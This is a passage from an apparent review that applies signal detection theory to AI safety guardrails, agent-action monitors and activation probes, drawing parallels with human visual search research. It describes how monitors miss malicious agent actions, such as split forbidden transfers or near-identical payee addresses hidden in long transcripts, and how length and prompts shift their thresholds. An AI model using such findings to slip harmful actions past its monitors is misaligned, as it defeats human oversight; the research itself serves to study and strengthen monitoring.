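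Stream's slope is uncertain because it is estimated from only two points, and its false alarms at the longest length were only 77 and 46 out of 1,600. Still, the result is a reason to be careful when interpreting the other guardrails' results. LlamaGuard3 has a single mode, so its slope is unknown. If it were as steep as Stream's, a stricter threshold could explain all of LlamaGuard3's decline too.

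Researchers could settle this by recording the probability that each guardrail assigns to "unsafe" instead of only the label. They could then compare the AUC at each length, which is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

### Monitors that become more suspicious

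Some monitors instead flag more as inputs grow. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They made benign and malicious versions of the same transcripts. In some malicious versions, the agent paid an email address that was one letter different from the right one. In others, it split a large forbidden transfer into several small ones. The researchers added unrelated email and file searches to produce transcripts from under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens. Seven Claude models of the 3.5 to 4.5 generations then rated each transcript for suspicion from 1 to 5.

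The main measure was the "suspicion gap", the average score of malicious transcripts minus the average score of benign ones. Yang and colleagues report that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave benign transcripts higher scores than malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they discuss in most detail, the gap was close to zero beyond 50,000 tokens.

A low threshold, which the word "paranoid" suggests, would not close the gap between the two averages. If a monitor became more suspicious of everything, both averages would rise together and the gap would stay the same, at least until scores began to pile up at the maximum of 5. Laubrock (2026) makes the general point in *Represented but misread* that a bias towards one answer affects all texts alike, so performance below chance means that the evidence itself is in the wrong order. The monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* had lost sensitivity,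 whether or not their threshold had also changed.

It is hard to say how much they lost. The gap is measured in rating points and does not account for the spread of scores, so it cannot be converted into *d′*. There were also only 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position. The added searches made up about 10% of the shortest split-payment transcripts and 6% of the longest, so dilution by these searches cannot explain why detection got worse there. One of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, also refused to rate at least 80% of the split-payment transcripts at every length.

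Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, measured both hits and false alarms. Their monitors reviewed an agent's planned actions before it carried them out. Each test paired a correct plan with a copy whose final action was wrong, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer had not asked for. The monitor saw only the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of each plan and judged the two plans separately. The table shows the results, in percent, on customer-service tasks for a shop.

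| Actions reviewed | Llama-3.3-70B: errors caught | Correct plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: errors caught | Correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 98.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 19.4 | 100 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 54.8 | 100 | 32.3 |
| 5 | 91.5 | 80.6 | 100 | 74.2 |
| 8 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 100 | 100 |

Both monitors caught more errors with longer windows, but Claude Opus 4.8 went from near-perfect judgement to rejecting every plan. For Llama, *d′* fell from about 1.7 at two actions to 0.4 at eight, while *c* fell from about zero to −1.7. With only 31 correct plans, a different verdict on one of them would change the final *d′* by 0.2 to 0.3, but the direction is clear. All six monitors in the study were best at telling good plans from bad when they reviewed one or two actions.

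Han and colleagues also asked the monitors for an error probability to calculate the AUC. On the shop tasks, the AUC fell for every monitor from two actions to eight, so adjusting the threshold could not restore the lost performance. On a second set of tasks, with programs that operate several apps, the AUC fell for the smallest monitor, but they detected no change for the other five. On those tasks, a drifting threshold may be the main problem.

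Length was not the cause, however. The longer windows in this study contained fewer tokens, because the researchers withheld the results of every action in the window, as if the agent had not yet run it. A monitor reviewing eight actions could not see, for example, the lookup result that would have confirmed an order number. When Han and colleagues restored the results for Llama on the shop tasks, it rejected 29% of correct plans at eight actions instead of 93.5%, and still caught 74% to 80% of errors. Adding the same amount of meaningless padding did not help. On the app tasks, restoring the results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, so something else must have contributed.

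These monitors became more suspicious because they lacked information, whereas the guardrails became less suspicious when given a lot of harmless information, which may explain much of the contrast. Chen and colleagues had removed anything alarming from their filler, while a transcript of payments contains plenty that a monitor might flag. The instructions also differ, since guardrails check a text against a list of harms, while the monitor in *Paranoid Monitors* had to look for anything the user might find concerning.

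Instructions can shift a threshold substantially. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before a conversation. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Average *c* was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. *d′* varied less, and not consistently across models. More detailed instructions made models more likely to refuse without reliably making them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The three newest models were tested on only about 30 requests each, so the evidence for them is limited.

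No experiment has yet varied these factors together, using the same monitor, the same harmful actions, and both bland and questionable filler. Whether the threshold rises or falls probably depends on the filler and the instructions, so an operator cannot assume that a threshold set on short inputs will err on the side of caution with longer ones.

### Why people miss rare targets

People's thresholds also shift, and one cause that psychologists have studied in detail is how often a target appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets appeared on 1% of trials instead of 50%. This low-prevalence effect is a concern in hospitals and airports, where the targets are tumours and weapons and nearly every image contains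 none.

Experts show the effect as well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening workload over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during regular screening than when they later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer.

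When targets are rare, people may miss more of them because they set a stricter threshold, requiring more evidence before they accept that an item is a target. They may also give up sooner, answering "absent" without having looked at everything. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that both occur. As targets became rarer, the threshold rose and people answered "absent" faster, but sensitivity (*d′*) and the time taken to find targets did not change.

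*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large effect. The average difference in sensitivity was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The criterion shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback keeps reminding people how rare targets are, because at low prevalence it mostly confirms that there was no target.

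The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Also, fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

The meta-analysis does not show how much of the effect is due to early quitting, because *d′* and *c* are calculated only from the final answers. Someone who stops early inspects fewer distractors as well as fewer targets, so false alarms can fall along with hits, which looks like a stricter threshold. Separating early quitting from a stricter threshold requires eye tracking, response times or a task in which people cannot quit early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which 76% of the misses at 10% prevalence were targets that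 people had never looked at.

Becker and colleagues then tested a task in which no one could quit a search early. Participants watched 24 letter-like shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw the target, with no separate trials and no "absent" key. Other participants searched still displays of the same shapes. Averaged over both tasks, people found 48.4% of targets when 40% of the displays (or six-second stretches of the moving task) contained one, and 43.5% when 10% did. The drop was about as large in the moving task as in the still one, which early quitting alone would not predict.

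In a second experiment, participants looked for two targets at once, one common and one rare, and found 41.4% of the common ones and 36.8% of the rare ones. In every case, half of the displays contained a target, so participants had no reason to give up sooner when the rare one was present.

Becker and colleagues propose a third mechanism, an "activation threshold". They suggest that the visual system first roughly rates how much each item resembles the target, and that people look closely only at items rated above a threshold. When targets are rare, the threshold rises, so people inspect fewer items whether or not they can end the search early. This would also explain why people never look at most of the targets they miss. The experiments did not track eye movements, so they do not test the idea directly, and some participants may have just stopped watching for a while. The effect was only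 about five percentage points, much smaller than the 23 points found in 2005, although the difference in prevalence was smaller too.

Expectations can shift the threshold even when targets appear just as often. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Its threshold (*c*) fell, and its sensitivity (*d′*) did not change detectably.

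### Rare inputs and small shares

The low-prevalence effect resembles dilution in that people or detectors miss more targets when targets are scarce, but the scarcity is of a different kind. In the still displays of Becker and colleagues, a target was always one item among 24, and only the proportion of displays with a target changed. In SafetyNIAH, 58% of the inputs were harmful at every length, while the harmful share within each input shrank. Its extra misses therefore cannot be explained by harmful inputs becoming rarer. The closer human parallel to dilution is a larger set size, with more distractors around a single target.

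If a detector's scores depend only on the current input, *H* and *F* don't change with how rare harmful inputs are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) relies on this to calculate precision at low prevalence from ordinary test results. If 1% of inputs are harmful, about seven in ten alerts from a detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% are false. The people who deal with these alerts remember earlier ones, so they may raise the threshold or start to dismiss alerts too quickly. This would reintroduce the low-prevalence effect into the system, even though the detector itself is not subject to it.

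### What a detector without memory could share with people

A guardrail normally starts each call with the same weights and no record of earlier calls, and it gets no feedback after each verdict. A thousand harmless inputs in a row therefore cannot bias it toward treating harm as rare, but its prompt, its training or the input itself still could.

The effect of the prompt is the easiest to test. Laubrock asked language models whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, and stated in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure the prompt stated. *d′* changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. This is much like the human pattern, although the models were so poor at the task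 that their sensitivity could not have fallen much.

The models often shifted by the wrong amount. Going from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds of answering "AI" by 16. On a logarithmic scale, models without assistant training shifted by 6% to 51% of this amount. After assistant training, five of the six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Telling a monitor in its prompt that sabotage is rare could therefore make it miss more sabotage than the prompt's author intended.

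Training could have a similar effect. If most of the long texts in a guardrail's training data were harmless, the guardrail could learn to treat length as evidence of safety. This would produce the drop in both hits and false alarms that SafetyNIAH found. This is a conjecture, but developers could check it by counting how many of their long training examples have each label.

The input may matter most for monitors. A transcript in which 300 ordinary commands precede one harmful command resembles a whole search session with rare targets, all in view at once, more than a single search trial. A monitor could infer from the first 300 commands that the agent behaves well, and then require stronger evidence to flag the next one. The list experiment by Ghorbanpour and Fraser gives this idea some support, since Llama-3 flagged far fewer harmless sentences when it read them together and could see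 how common harm was.

A guardrail that only returns a label can't quit early, because it processes every token before it answers. But a monitor that reasons before its verdict could check a few suspicious steps, find an innocent explanation for each and answer without considering the rest. *Classifier context rot* found that a larger reasoning budget usually raised the hit rate. This is consistent with monitors sometimes stopping too soon, but extra reasoning could also help in other ways.

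A simple experiment would show how much a low prior probability of harm contributes to misses in long transcripts. Researchers could run a monitor on the same long transcripts with two prompts, one of which states that half of all such transcripts contain a harmful action. If the monitor had missed harm because it assigned harm a low prior probability, this statement should increase both hits and false alarms while *d′* stays the same. If the monitor had failed to extract the evidence, the statement would mostly add false alarms.

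## Why more items produce more errors without any capacity limit

A guardrail could lose sensitivity on long inputs simply because they contain more passages it could misjudge. The signal detection model of visual search gives exact predictions of how this would affect hits and false alarms.

### The strongest response decides

In this model, each item evokes a noisy response that measures how much the item looks like the target. Responses to distractors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and responses to the target follow the same curve shifted up by *d′*. Under the max rule, the observer considers only the strongest response in the display. Verghese notes that this rule is close to optimal when there is a single target and the noise in each response is unrelated to the noise in the others.

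In her worked example, an observer sees two displays, one after the other, and must say which contained a line tilted at 45 degrees. The observer picks the display with the higher maximum response. The distractors are vertical in the easy version and tilted close to the target's angle in the hard version. The table gives the calculated share of correct answers, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Items per display | Hard target | Easy target |
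|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.778 | 0.998 |
| 32 | 0.680 | 0.996 |

The model processes each of the 32 lines as well as it would process a single line. Accuracy on the hard target still falls because the strongest of many distractor responses is usually much stronger than a typical one. The hard target has a *d′* of about 2, so the strongest of 32 distractor responses often exceeds the target's response. This rarely happens with the easy target, which has a *d′* above 4.

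Some correct answers are also lucky. With 32 items per display, the hard target evokes the strongest of all 64 responses in only about 37% of trials. In the other trials a distractor evokes the strongest response, but almost half the time that distractor is in the same display as the target, so the answer is still correct.

Verghese concludes that the effect of set size depends on how easily the observer can tell target from distractor, and that it varies continuously between the two extremes. The decline also becomes more gradual in large displays, because the maximum rises slowly. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) derive how far a target must stand out from *n* independent distractors for accuracy to hold steady. For large *n*, this margin grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations,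 so going from a thousand distractors to a million raises it by only about 1.5 standard deviations.

### Answering yes or no

A text detector has one input to judge and no second one to compare it with, so it needs a threshold, λ. It reports harm if any response exceeds λ. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The response to a distractor stays below λ with probability Φ(λ), and all *n* of them stay below it with probability Φ(λ)^*n*. The false-alarm rate is therefore

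*F* = 1 − Φ(λ)^*n*

An input with a target has *n* − 1 distractors. The target's own response stays below λ with probability Φ(λ − *d′*), and the detector misses only if every response stays below, so

*H* = 1 − Φ(λ − *d′*) Φ(λ)^(*n* − 1)

The table applies these formulas to a target with *d′* = 2. The middle columns keep λ at 1.5, and the last two raise it just enough to hold false alarms at their original level.

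| Items | Hits, λ = 1.5 | False alarms, λ = 1.5 | λ that keeps false alarms at 7% | Hits at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 7% | 1.50 | 69% |
| 8 | 81% | 42% | 2.38 | 39% |
| 32 | 96% | 89% | 2.85 | 25% |

With a fixed threshold, the hit rate rises as items are added. The target still exceeds the threshold only 69% of the time, and all the extra hits come from distractors that exceed it in inputs that also contain a target. Sensitivity calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates drops from 2.0 to 1.1 and then to 0.6. An operator who could not tolerate the false alarms would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would then miss the target in three quarters of the 32-item inputs that contain one.

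People's hit rates fall as displays grow, which a fixed threshold cannot explain. In Barrett and Zobay's (2014) *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, 14 students looked for a bar of a given tilt among 4 to 16 bars. When they had only one target, accuracy fell from 90% with 4 bars to 78% with 16. The formulas above fitted the results reasonably well with one value of *d′* for all set sizes, if the threshold could change. In the best-fitting version, the threshold rose from 2.07 with 4 bars to 2.40 with 16. A constant false-alarm rate would have required a threshold of about 2.6 with 16 bars, so on these average figures people made up for only part of the extra noise.

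Barrett and Zobay fitted a separate threshold for every set size, which made the model very flexible. Constant sensitivity fits the data, but a small loss of sensitivity with each added item might fit too. The students could also move their eyes, and items in a crowded display can interfere with one another in ways the model leaves out.

### How well the max rule describes people

Palmer, Verghese and Pavel (2000), in *The psychophysics of visual search*, reviewed the evidence from simple searches, which are designed to minimize the effects of eye movements and crowding. They compared three versions of signal detection theory with high-threshold theory, in which a distractor never evokes a response strong enough to be mistaken for a target and false alarms are guesses. They compared the theories on the effects of set size, discriminability, number of targets, bias, added noise and variation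 among distractors. In almost every case, the results contradicted high-threshold theory and agreed with all three versions of signal detection theory. They concluded that noise and a decision rule can account for simple search without assuming limited capacity or one-by-one inspection. Eckstein, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *A signal detection model predicts the effects of set size*, extended the model to conjunction search.

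The data do not require a capacity limit, but they leave open whether people have one in harder tasks. Eckstein (1998) points out that no experimental design can remove an observer's internal noise. Researchers therefore have to calculate the decline that noise alone would cause and compare it with the decline they observe.

The max rule also predicts that errors in clutter should feel certain. Baldassi, Megna and Burr (2006), in *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors*, tested this by showing people a ring of up to 16 striped patches for a tenth of a second. All but one were vertical, and that one tilted slightly clockwise or anticlockwise. People reported the direction and size of the tilt. When only one patch was shown, people who got the direction wrong usually reported a very small tilt. With 16 patches, the average tilt reported on such errors was about four times as large, close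 to what the max rule predicts. The strongest of 16 noisy responses is nearly always strong, whether or not it comes from the target.

In a separate test, four people rated their confidence instead. They gave 60% of their errors the lowest rating when there was one patch, and 30% when there were 16. The effect disappeared when a ring marked the relevant patch among all 16, so interference between neighbouring patches does not explain it. Difficulty does not explain it either, because adding random tilt to a single patch made the task harder without producing confident errors. The whole study had only ten observers, two of them authors, but the pattern was consistent across them.

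The experiment also counts against the idea that people add up or average the responses. If they did, they would have reported mostly small tilts, because an average of many independent responses clusters around one central value. Instead, their reports formed two clusters, one on each side of vertical. Baldassi and colleagues caution that other rules giving extra weight to strong responses, such as squaring them before adding, would also fit the results.

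The size of the decline had been much less informative in an earlier study of the same kind of task. Baldassi and Verghese (2002), in *Comparing integration rules in visual search*, found that a max rule and a summation rule both predicted how fast the smallest detectable tilt grows with set size. Only the shape of the curves relating accuracy to tilt favoured the max rule.

Independence is an approximation even in vision. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) found that people did slightly better than would be possible if the information from different locations were independent. Correlated neural noise is one of three factors in their explanation. Noise that affects all locations alike does little harm to an observer who compares them.

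### The averaging rule

A detector could instead base its verdict on the mean response over all items. With *n* independent responses, the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. One target raises the mean by *d′*/*n*, because the target contributes only one of the *n* responses. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the sensitivity of the average:

effective *d′* = (*d′*/*n*) / (1/√*n*) = *d′*/√*n*

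A target with *d′* = 2 therefore has an effective *d′* of 0.71 among 8 items and 0.35 among 32. If the detector adjusts its threshold to keep false alarms at 7%, it catches 21% of targets among 8 items and 13% among 32. The max rule caught 39% and 25% at the same false-alarm rate, so averaging is worse than the max rule for finding a single target.

The two rules differ even more when the threshold stays fixed. Averaging pulls every input's score towards the typical response to a distractor, which lies below any sensible threshold, so hits and false alarms both fall:

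*F* = 1 − Φ(λ√*n*)

*H* = 1 − Φ(λ√*n* − *d′*/√*n*)

With λ = 1.5 and *d′* = 2 again, adding a second item lowers the hit rate from 69% to 24% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 1.7%. With four items, the hit rate is 2.3% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

Averaging does better when the evidence is spread out. If *m* of the *n* items are targets, the effective *d′* is *md′*/√*n*, which grows with *n* when every item is a target. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared averaging with taking the maximum over tokens on a related task, detecting false statements in answers about 740 tokens long. An answer counted as false if at least a tenth of its checked names and facts lacked support, so there was often more than one error to find. Taking the maximum clearly beat averaging on answers from one Llama model, and the two methods tied on answers from a larger one.

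### Detectors with a known rule

A guardrail learns its rule for combining evidence during training, and nobody can inspect that rule directly. Designers do choose the rule for a probe, which is a small classifier that scores each token using the numbers a language model computes for it. The rule turns thousands of token scores into one verdict. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several such rules, including the mean, the maximum and the highest average over any short run of tokens.

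Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They did most of the training and set the thresholds using only short prompts, then tested the probes on both short and long ones. The results are therefore a good test of what each rule does when the threshold does not adapt to length. The long harmless prompts were ordinary coding requests from the short test set, padded with public code to more than 900,000 tokens on average. The long attacks had similar padding but used different requests from the short ones.

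| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximum, 20-head version | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum, standard version | 15.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

(The two "maximum" probes have several heads, each of which scores every token in its own way. They take the maximum for each head and add these up.)

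The error rates moved in the directions the formulas predict. Averaging halved false alarms but made the probe miss nearly all long attacks, and taking the maximum eliminated misses but raised false alarms. The sizes of these changes depend heavily on the probe. If the standard version's token scores were independent, and the short harmless prompts were as long as 10,000 tokens, its false-alarm rate on the long ones should have reached about 24%. The actual rate was 7.8%, and the gap would be wider if the short prompts were shorter than 10,000 tokens. Padding with more code evidently adds less than one new chance for error per token.

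The probe in the last row combines the two rules by averaging within each ten-token window and then taking the highest average. Averaging reduces noise where harmful content fills the window, and taking the maximum prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting that window's average.

Averaging can also work if the weights are right. A probe that took a learned weighted average missed 88% of long attacks when trained on short prompts, but only 1.3% when trained on long ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

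### Which rule guardrails resemble

In 11 of the 15 configurations that Chen and colleagues tested on SafetyNIAH, hits and false alarms both became rarer as inputs grew. Averaging predicts this pattern, whereas a max rule with a fixed threshold predicts that both become more common.

One reason to doubt this comparison is that screening had already removed the filler chunks most likely to cause false alarms under a max rule. But if each passage evokes the same response as before, adding passages can never lower the strongest response in the input, so even perfectly bland filler could only keep false alarms constant. The screening can therefore explain why false alarms did not rise, but not why they fell or why hits were lost.

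The filler was also not entirely bland. Chen and colleagues applied the max rule literally by running six of the guardrails on separate chunks of each input and flagging the input if any chunk was judged unsafe. On 32,768-word inputs divided into 128 chunks, the average false-alarm rate was 45%, compared with 14% for a single chunk of the same size. With 512 smaller chunks, it was 75%. Part of this increase comes from cutting up the labelled text, since dividing a 256-word input into four raised the rate from 14% to 22%. When the guardrails read the long inputs whole, four of the six gave almost no unreadable answers, and those four had an average false-alarm rate of 8.5%, about half the rate on short inputs. Reading a long text whole is therefore very different, for these guardrails, from judging each part separately and reporting the worst.

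*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* independently found a shift in the same direction. Adding harmless Wikipedia documents to a prompt pushed guardrails towards "safe", which corrected some false alarms on safe queries but made the guardrails miss some unsafe ones. The paper suggests two explanations, neither of which involves averaging: guardrails may associate informational text with safety, or they may default to "safe" when the context becomes complicated.

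Simple averaging also predicts a much larger loss than Chen and colleagues observed. At 256 words, LlamaGuard3 caught 66% of harmful inputs, with a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. If it averaged independent responses with a fixed threshold, increasing the text to 1,024 words would cut its hit rate to about 3% and its false-alarm rate to 0.2%. The actual rates were 38% and 4.2%. A weighted average would decline more slowly if the harmful passage got more weight than the filler.

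When inputs were made of repeated copies, the hit rate fell as copies were added, which neither rule predicts. Averaging predicts no change, because the average of 300 identical responses is the same as one of them. The max rule predicts no change or an increase.

Deciding what counts as an item is also difficult. The formulas treat *n* responses as independent, but neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence, and a transformer's representation of each token contains information from other tokens. An input of 32,768 words holds around 100 chunks of random filler on largely unrelated subjects, so the effective set size could be closer to 100 than to the number of tokens.

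In a vision study of displays packed with random dots, Verghese and her colleagues modelled a grid of detectors covering the display instead of counting items. They took the strongest output, which predicted performance reasonably well. Overlapping windows of text could serve as the detectors in harmful-content detection.

The number of items easily confused with the target may matter more than the total number of items. Ghaffari and colleagues asked three models to look up a value among 300 records, keeping the length roughly constant. All three answered perfectly when the other records were unrelated to the target. When every record had the same format, accuracy dropped to 89% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 97% for GPT-4.1, while the third model, Gemma 3, failed to process most of the inputs. In another test, GPT-4o had to find a fact among similar decoys in a passage of a novel. It was right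 in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Ten trials per length are too few to show how accuracy declines as length increases.

Correlated responses would change the size of the effects, but they would not make a max rule with a fixed threshold produce fewer hits. Hits would fall only if the threshold rose or the response to the harmful passage weakened when other text surrounded it. A weaker response could come from a capacity limit or from an ordinary effect of context, such as a violent sentence seeming less alarming in an article about history.

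A threshold that rises with input length is the hardest alternative to rule out. A max rule with no capacity limit reproduces LlamaGuard3's hit and false-alarm rates at 32,768 words if the set size rises from 1 to about 11 and the threshold from 1.4 to 2.9. This is weak evidence for the max rule, because a model with two adjustable numbers can fit a wide range of such rates. But these two rates cannot distinguish averaging from a max rule whose threshold rises with length, as people's thresholds seem to do.

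A guardrail's output cut-off is fixed, so any such adjustment would have to happen earlier, for example by judging the strongest passage only relative to the surrounding text. The visual system does something similar. Verghese describes recordings from monkeys and cats in which surrounding texture reduced cells' responses by 34% on average, and she suggests modelling this by dividing each cell's response by the activity of its neighbours.

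The threshold for flagging could also fall as inputs get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that an AI overseer is more inclined to reject the result of a procedure when the record of it is longer, because each additional step gives the overseer something else to doubt. False alarms would then rise with length even without a max rule, so a monitor that becomes more suspicious is not necessarily reacting to the most alarming passage.

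As with the tilted patches, the distribution of responses would be more informative than the error rates. Researchers could record the "unsafe" score a guardrail gives each harmless input at several lengths. If the guardrail averages its responses, the scores should bunch together as the text gets longer, and the few remaining false alarms should barely pass the cut-off. If its threshold has simply risen, the scores should move down together and keep their spread. If it takes the maximum of the raw responses, the scores should rise, and false alarms should score as high as real detections.

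## Feature and conjunction search in people and vision-language models

Noise explains why people find it harder to spot a slightly tilted line among more vertical lines. The main argument for a capacity limit came from a different task, conjunction search, in which only a combination of properties distinguishes the target. Researchers have recently run the same kind of experiment on vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

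### Feature integration theory

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) use "dimension" for a property such as colour or orientation, and "feature" for a particular value of it, such as red or vertical. They propose that the visual system registers features automatically and in parallel across the scene, but handles each dimension separately. This early stage can detect that something is red and something is vertical, but not that the same object is both. To find that out, people have to attend to one location at a time, which joins the features there into an object.

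Without attention, people may combine features wrongly. Kristjánsson and Egeth (2019), in *How feature integration theory integrated cognitive psychology, neurophysiology, and psychophysics*, give the example of someone who sees a red square and a blue triangle but reports a red triangle and a blue square. Treisman and Gelade call these errors illusory conjunctions.

The theory predicts that in feature search, where one property sets the target apart, the number of distractors should hardly affect search time. In conjunction search, people should have to check the items one by one. If each check takes *t* milliseconds and there is no target among *n* items, a person has to check them all, which takes *tn*. If there is a target, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the order of checking, so the person finds it after (*n* + 1)/2 checks on average, which takes *t*(*n* + 1)/2. Response times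 should therefore rise linearly with *n*, and twice as steeply when the target is absent.

### Looking for a green T

To test this, Treisman and Gelade had six people look for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, on cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. In the feature condition, the distractors were the same, but the target was either any blue letter or an S of any colour. People therefore had to watch for both colour and shape in each condition, but only the green T required them to combine the two. The last column of the table gives the time for 30 letters, calculated from the fitted lines.

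| Search | Slope, ms per item | Intercept, ms | Time with 30 letters, ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, target present | 28.7 | 398 | 1,259 |
| Conjunction, target absent | 67.1 | 397 | 2,410 |
| Feature, target present | 3.1 | 448 | 541 |
| Feature, target absent | 25.1 | 514 | 1,267 |

The conjunction results were close to the predictions. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation due to set size, and the slope was 2.3 times as steep when the target was absent as when it was present. With a single letter on the card, people identified a green T as fast as a blue letter or an S, so the green T was not hard to recognise in itself.

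The feature results fit less well. When there was no target, each extra letter added 25 milliseconds, almost as much as in a successful conjunction search. Treisman and Gelade suggest that a blue letter or an S is detected automatically when present, but that people who detect nothing tend to look through the display before answering "absent". This is plausible, but it means the flat slope, the best-known sign of parallel processing, appeared only when a target was present.

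Two people continued practicing conjunction search for 13 blocks, 1,664 trials in all. They became faster over about the first seven blocks, but their response times still rose linearly with set size.

A second experiment varied how easy it was to tell the items apart. When people looked for a red O among green Os and red Ns, the slopes were 20.5 milliseconds per item with a target and 39.5 without. When they looked for a green T among green Xs and blue Ts, in inks chosen to be very similar, the slopes were 55.1 and 92.4. Treisman and Gelade concluded that people still checked items one at a time but took longer on each. The noise model also predicts that set size matters more when items are similar, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Noise clearly affected the harder task, where people missed 21% of the targets in displays of 36 letters. The researchers also dropped two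 people who could not keep their misses on the large displays below 30%.

A third experiment tested whether similarity between the target and the distractors could alone explain why conjunctions are hard to find. A green T shares a property with every distractor, while a blue letter or an S resembles at most half of them. Treisman and Gelade reproduced this relationship with ellipses that varied only in size. The target was larger than half of the distractors and smaller than the other half. Search was even slower than for the green T, sometimes taking three seconds, but each extra ellipse added less time than the one before. They took this as evidence that a search can be slow even when people don't check items one by one.

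### Guidance and similarity

Kristjánsson and Egeth recount that Treisman herself called the theory "certainly too simple and also certainly wrong in some respects" in a 1988 lecture. One problem was that many conjunction searches are faster than checking every item one by one would allow, because people can skip items that obviously don't qualify. Someone who knows the target is green doesn't need to check the brown letters, and if half the letters are brown, skipping them halves the slope.

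Jeremy Wolfe, Kyle Cave and Susan Franzel built this idea into a model called Guided Search in 1989. Attention still moves from item to item, but features registered in parallel determine where it goes first. In a search for a green T, green items and T-shaped items both attract attention, and the target attracts the most because it is both green and T-shaped. These signals are noisy, so attention sometimes goes to a few distractors before it reaches the target. In the sixth version of the model, Wolfe (2021) combines five sources of guidance into a "priority map": how conspicuous an item is, how well its features match the target, the layout of the scene, what the person has recently searched for, and how valuable the items are.

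Duncan and Humphreys (1989), in *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, concluded that search becomes harder as distractors become more similar to the target and less similar to one another. In one of their tasks, described in the Open University's *Non-target effects*, people looked for an L among Ts, which are made of the same two strokes. Duncan and Humphreys proposed that the visual system groups similar distractors and suppresses them together, so search is harder when the distractors differ. They rejected the divisions between serial and parallel search and between features and conjunctions. In their account, conjunction search is hard because every distractor shares a property with the target and there are two kinds of distractor.

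On this view, feature and conjunction searches lie along a continuum. Guided Search implies much the same, because guidance can range from weak to strong.

### A million trials

In 1998, Wolfe checked whether search slopes fall into two classes by pooling 2,500 sessions from ten years of experiments in his laboratory, about a million trials by an estimated 650 people. The slopes formed a single peak with a long tail. If some searches were parallel and the rest serial, we might expect two clusters, one near zero and another around 20 or 30 milliseconds per item. The median slope was 8.4 milliseconds per item when a target was present and 20.1 when it was absent. A finer count of the slopes between 0 and 25 milliseconds showed no second peak either.

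On average, feature searches had the shallowest slopes, searches such as a T among Ls had the steepest, and conjunction searches fell in between, but the ranges overlapped a great deal. Wolfe concluded that nobody can tell from the slope alone whether a search is serial or parallel, and he criticised the common practice of treating 10 milliseconds per item as the boundary.

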